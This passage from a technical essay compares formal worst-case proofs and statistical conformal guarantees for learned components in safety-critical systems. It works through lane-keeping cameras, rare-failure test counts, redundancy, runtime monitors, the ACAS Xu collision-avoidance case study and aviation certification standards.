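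Premise 2 is much harder to defend, because a proof can be flawless and still cover the wrong cases. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives an example from outside control. A verifier may prove that small pixel changes cannot fool a detector of manipulated images, but this does not protect against a genuine photograph with a false caption, because no pixels have changed. A lane camera has the same problem when it takes a clear picture of old markings that a road crew forgot to remove.

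*Science of Safe AI* calls explicit assumptions crucial to reliability. Engineers can check the model's stated assumptions one by one and add, for example, a detector for a blocked lens, but they can't check assumptions they haven't thought of.

Premise 3 doesn't account for the size of the bound. The lane camera needs a bound below 0.9 m, so the sound bound of 2.9 m obtained by clipping is too large to be useful, while the conformal limit of 0.4 m is small enough. Participants in the workshop that led to *Science of Safe AI* also worried that over-approximating the worst case could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe. For instance, a car that brakes for nonexistent obstacles may be hit from behind.

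These objections apply only to loose bounds. If premise 2 holds, a proven error bound of 0.4 m for every case in the model would be better than 95% coverage at 0.4 m.

### The argument for statistical guarantees

The opposing argument says that statistical guarantees are more trustworthy for real cameras:

1. A statistical guarantee needs no model of the environment.
2. Its data come from the real camera, so they include effects that nobody knows how to model.
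3. The probability of failure it permits is low enough for the safety claim.

The objection to premise 1 is that exchangeability is itself an assumption about the environment, and it fails under distribution shift. Getting from an error bound to a claim about the car also requires a model of how the car moves. Exchangeability is still a much weaker assumption than a camera model. If engineers choose calibration drives at random from all the drives in a year, those drives are exchangeable with another random drive from the same year, regardless of the lens's optics. Random sampling cannot establish exchangeability with next year's drives, though, because they haven't happened yet.

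Premise 2 is true only if the data really come from the camera. In both case studies by Geng and colleagues, the calibration runs came from a simulator, which is a model of the environment. Real data can also miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs on one drive in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 999 calibration drives includes it. A defender can answer that such a condition adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the average failure rate. This answer is good if the safety claim can tolerate that rate, so the argument then depends on premise 3.

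At 95% coverage, premise 3 is false for a car. If someone drives to work and back every day, the error would exceed its limit about once every ten working days. Not every violation takes the car out of its lane, but no manufacturer could defend such a rate. Engineers can choose a smaller α, but they need data from more drives to do so, and the number of drives becomes impractical for the failure rates that aviation demands.

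### Neither guarantee implies the other

A statistical guarantee with any α above zero says nothing about the worst case, because the permitted violations can be arbitrarily large. The other direction is less obvious. Suppose that engineers have proved a bound η for every case in a set S, and that a new drive stays within S with probability at least 1 − γ. Then

P(all errors on the drive are at most η) ≥ 1 − γ.

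The proof gives η but not γ, which depends on the road. To estimate γ, engineers have to sample real drives and check whether each one stayed within S. If 59 independent drives all stayed within S, they can say with 95% confidence that γ is at most 5%. A worst-case proof therefore has to be combined with statistical evidence to support a claim about how probable safety is on a real road.

Kekatos and colleagues reach the same view of the two guarantees in their survey of 121 works. They write that formal verification gives a universal guarantee over a stated model, while conformal prediction gives a probability under assumptions such as exchangeability, and "Neither orders the other." They recommend verification wherever a specification can be written, conformal methods elsewhere, and an explicit statement of which method covers which component. Their recommendation is a proposal, not an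 experimental result, but the inequality above supports it.

They also found no framework that combines guarantees for separate components into one for a whole fact-checking system. Control researchers have gone further. A theorem by Geng and colleagues combines a statistical error limit with a sound reachability analysis, but only for one learned component with known equations. *Science of Safe AI* says it is difficult to integrate statistical guarantees into the analysis of larger systems that mix AI with traditional software, and argues that training should account for both statistical and worst-case guarantees.

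### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

The formula for held-out testing also shows how many independent runs without a failure, N, engineers need to rule out a failure rate of ε. For 95% confidence, (1 − ε)^N must be at most 0.05, so

N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Total time if each run lasts one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2.5 days |
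| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740. Accepting less confidence doesn't reduce the number of runs much. Even 50% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1 billion takes 693 million runs.

A million cars each driving an hour a day would complete 3 billion hours in about eight years. But passengers would face the unknown risk during that time, and every update to the network would restart the count.

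The bottom row matters because civil aviation requires some safety-critical equipment to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. According to the paper, test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

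They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As they recalled in 2011, even the combined evidence for a system from testing, redundancy and good engineering practice often fell several orders of magnitude short of the dependability requirement. They said society could accept such a system with limited confidence, reject it or relax the requirement, and that relaxing the requirement should be an open decision about acceptable risk.

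Littlewood and Strigini call it absurd to apply one limit to every system, although readers often credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

### Simulation, redundancy and monitors

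#### Simulating the rare cases

Computers have become much faster since 1993. If each of 10,000 machines simulates 1,000 hours of driving per hour, they can simulate 3 billion hours in about 12 days. That speed is plausible for a simple vehicle model, but not for one that renders every camera image.

Rare-event simulation reduces the work further by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose that the system can fail only in a condition C that occurs on one drive in a million. Then

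P(failure) = P(C) × P(failure given C).

After 2,995 simulated drives in condition C without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the second factor is below 1 in 1,000. The product is then below 1 in 1 billion.

This calculation is correct, but its inputs are hard to establish. The engineers have to show that C is as rare as they claim, that no failures occur outside it, and that the simulator is accurate enough. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that occurs on one drive in a million, its estimate can be wrong by a thousand times the rate they are claiming. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that once simulation makes it possible to run enough tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted completely.

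#### Redundant systems

Multiplying the small error probabilities of redundant components avoids the problem only if their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, each wrong once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, they say, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

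Testing cannot establish independence at this level. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would hardly ever fail together. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

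Engineers have even less reason to assume that learned components fail independently. Two camera networks may share training data, and low sun can blind both cameras at once. A radar would probably fail under different conditions, but engineers would still have to measure how often the radar and camera fail together.

#### Runtime monitors

A monitor that catches 99% of failures and switches to a safe fallback reduces a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures, engineers must test it on 299 failures, and it must catch all of them. At one failure per 10,000 drives, they would have to record about 3 million drives. They can create failures artificially instead, but these may be easier to detect than real ones. A monitor also usually has no access to the true values while the vehicle is operating (*Science of Safe AI*).

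Proofs can contribute to such a design in a way that test counts cannot. Littlewood and Strigini describe avoiding bugs and proving their absence as evidence for the "probability of perfection", meaning the probability that the software has no faults at all. Suppose that the learned controller fails on one drive in 10,000 and that engineers are 99% confident that a simple monitor is perfect. If these two facts are unrelated, the probability that both fail on a drive is at most

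0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

This is a weaker requirement than independence between two programs' errors, because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't change from drive to drive. But a monitor that uses the same blinded camera isn't perfect in the sense the argument requires. The 99% figure is also a judgement, and such judgements have a poor record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

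### A test case: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early prototype of the table in about 3 MB.

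The verification competition includes the ACAS Xu networks, and several tools now solve every ACAS Xu instance. The competition's properties concern only one output at a time. A typical property in this literature is that the networks command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property doesn't show that the turn avoids a collision or that the next advisory won't reverse it.

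Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the whole loop under assumptions that favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

Once a second, the networks select no turn, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

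The analysis works backwards from these failures:

1. Divide all the failure states into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Keep the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before running the networks so that step 3 is a finite check. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, they replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

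#### What exhaustive analysis found

The full analysis had 1,267,200 cells to check, but it usually found a real failure within a minute. (Bak and Tran call these failures collisions, although some would be near misses.) In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but very different inputs to a network, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

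For comparison, they ran 300 million random simulations under the same assumptions. Half were at a constant altitude difference of zero, and in the other half the aircraft were approaching the same altitude:

| | Same altitude | Approaching the same altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
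| Highest speed reported from the exhaustive analysis | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation showed that the system was unsafe, but it missed the collisions at higher speeds and those with slow intruders. In the same-altitude simulations, every intruder involved in a collision flew at 927.6 ft/s or faster, while the exhaustive analysis found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1 ft/s.

The right-hand column shows that a statistical claim can be correct even when the system has a serious fault. A batch of 1.5 million simulations has about a 93% chance of containing no collision. If it contained none, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500,000 such encounters end in a collision. This would be true, since the actual rate is about 1 in 21 million, but every aircraft that enters one of the dangerous encounters and follows the advice will collide.

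An earlier evaluation used 1.5 million encounters that were more realistic and included sensor noise, and it estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that this evaluation could not show whether the noise or the system itself caused the near collisions. If the sensors are perfect and compliance is immediate, any near collision must be caused by the system.

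#### What the proof covers

Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs has no collisions when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

The same favourable assumptions that make the counterexamples convincing weaken this proof, which doesn't cover sensor noise, delayed turns or an intruder that manoeuvres. It also doesn't cover the original networks, so a manufacturer relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software. The analysis checks separation only once a second, but two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s can pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

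Other studies have allowed for more uncertainty in simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source examples inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS is the climb-or-descend system in the reachability benchmarks. According to Bak and Tran, a related HorizontalCAS method can include sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it fixed both aircraft's speeds and still needed 227 hours of processor time. Under ideal assumptions and with the same fixed speeds, their own method took about a minute to prove that the larger ACAS Xu networks were safe with rounded inputs.

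### What certification guidance asks for

Aviation authorities already certify software whose failure rate nobody can measure. They do so largely by requiring developers to follow a prescribed process. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the older standard DO-178B as demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the software met that demand. Some readers called this summary a caricature, while others used the same argument to defend the standard.

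Learned components fit this process badly because engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights as they can to lines of code. In 2021, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need.

#### European aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority. EASA presents this non-binding consultation document as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or collaborate with them, and that EASA planned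 a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

In its 2026 paper *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It lists requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control, controls on data quality and representativeness, and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment.

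Worst-case and statistical guarantees could both contribute to this list, which doesn't require a choice between them. A sound bound could serve as verification evidence if its model covers the declared domain. A conformal limit could support a performance claim if the calibration data represent that domain, and monitoring could reveal when they no longer do. Neither would be enough alone, because the list also covers how developers manage their data and software.

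#### Industry standards

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aircraft systems with machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed the end of 2026. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes a development lifecycle as the core of the standard, so the standard emphasises how developers build and check a component.

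The committee has also published a taxonomy, but a manufacturer cannot use it to justify either kind of error bound, because SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) states that the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. *Science of Safe AI* nevertheless lists the taxonomy among its safety standards.

*Science of Safe AI* lists UL 4600 for autonomous driving. The only ISO document it lists is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI in general rather than road vehicles. ISO technical reports provide information but do not set requirements.
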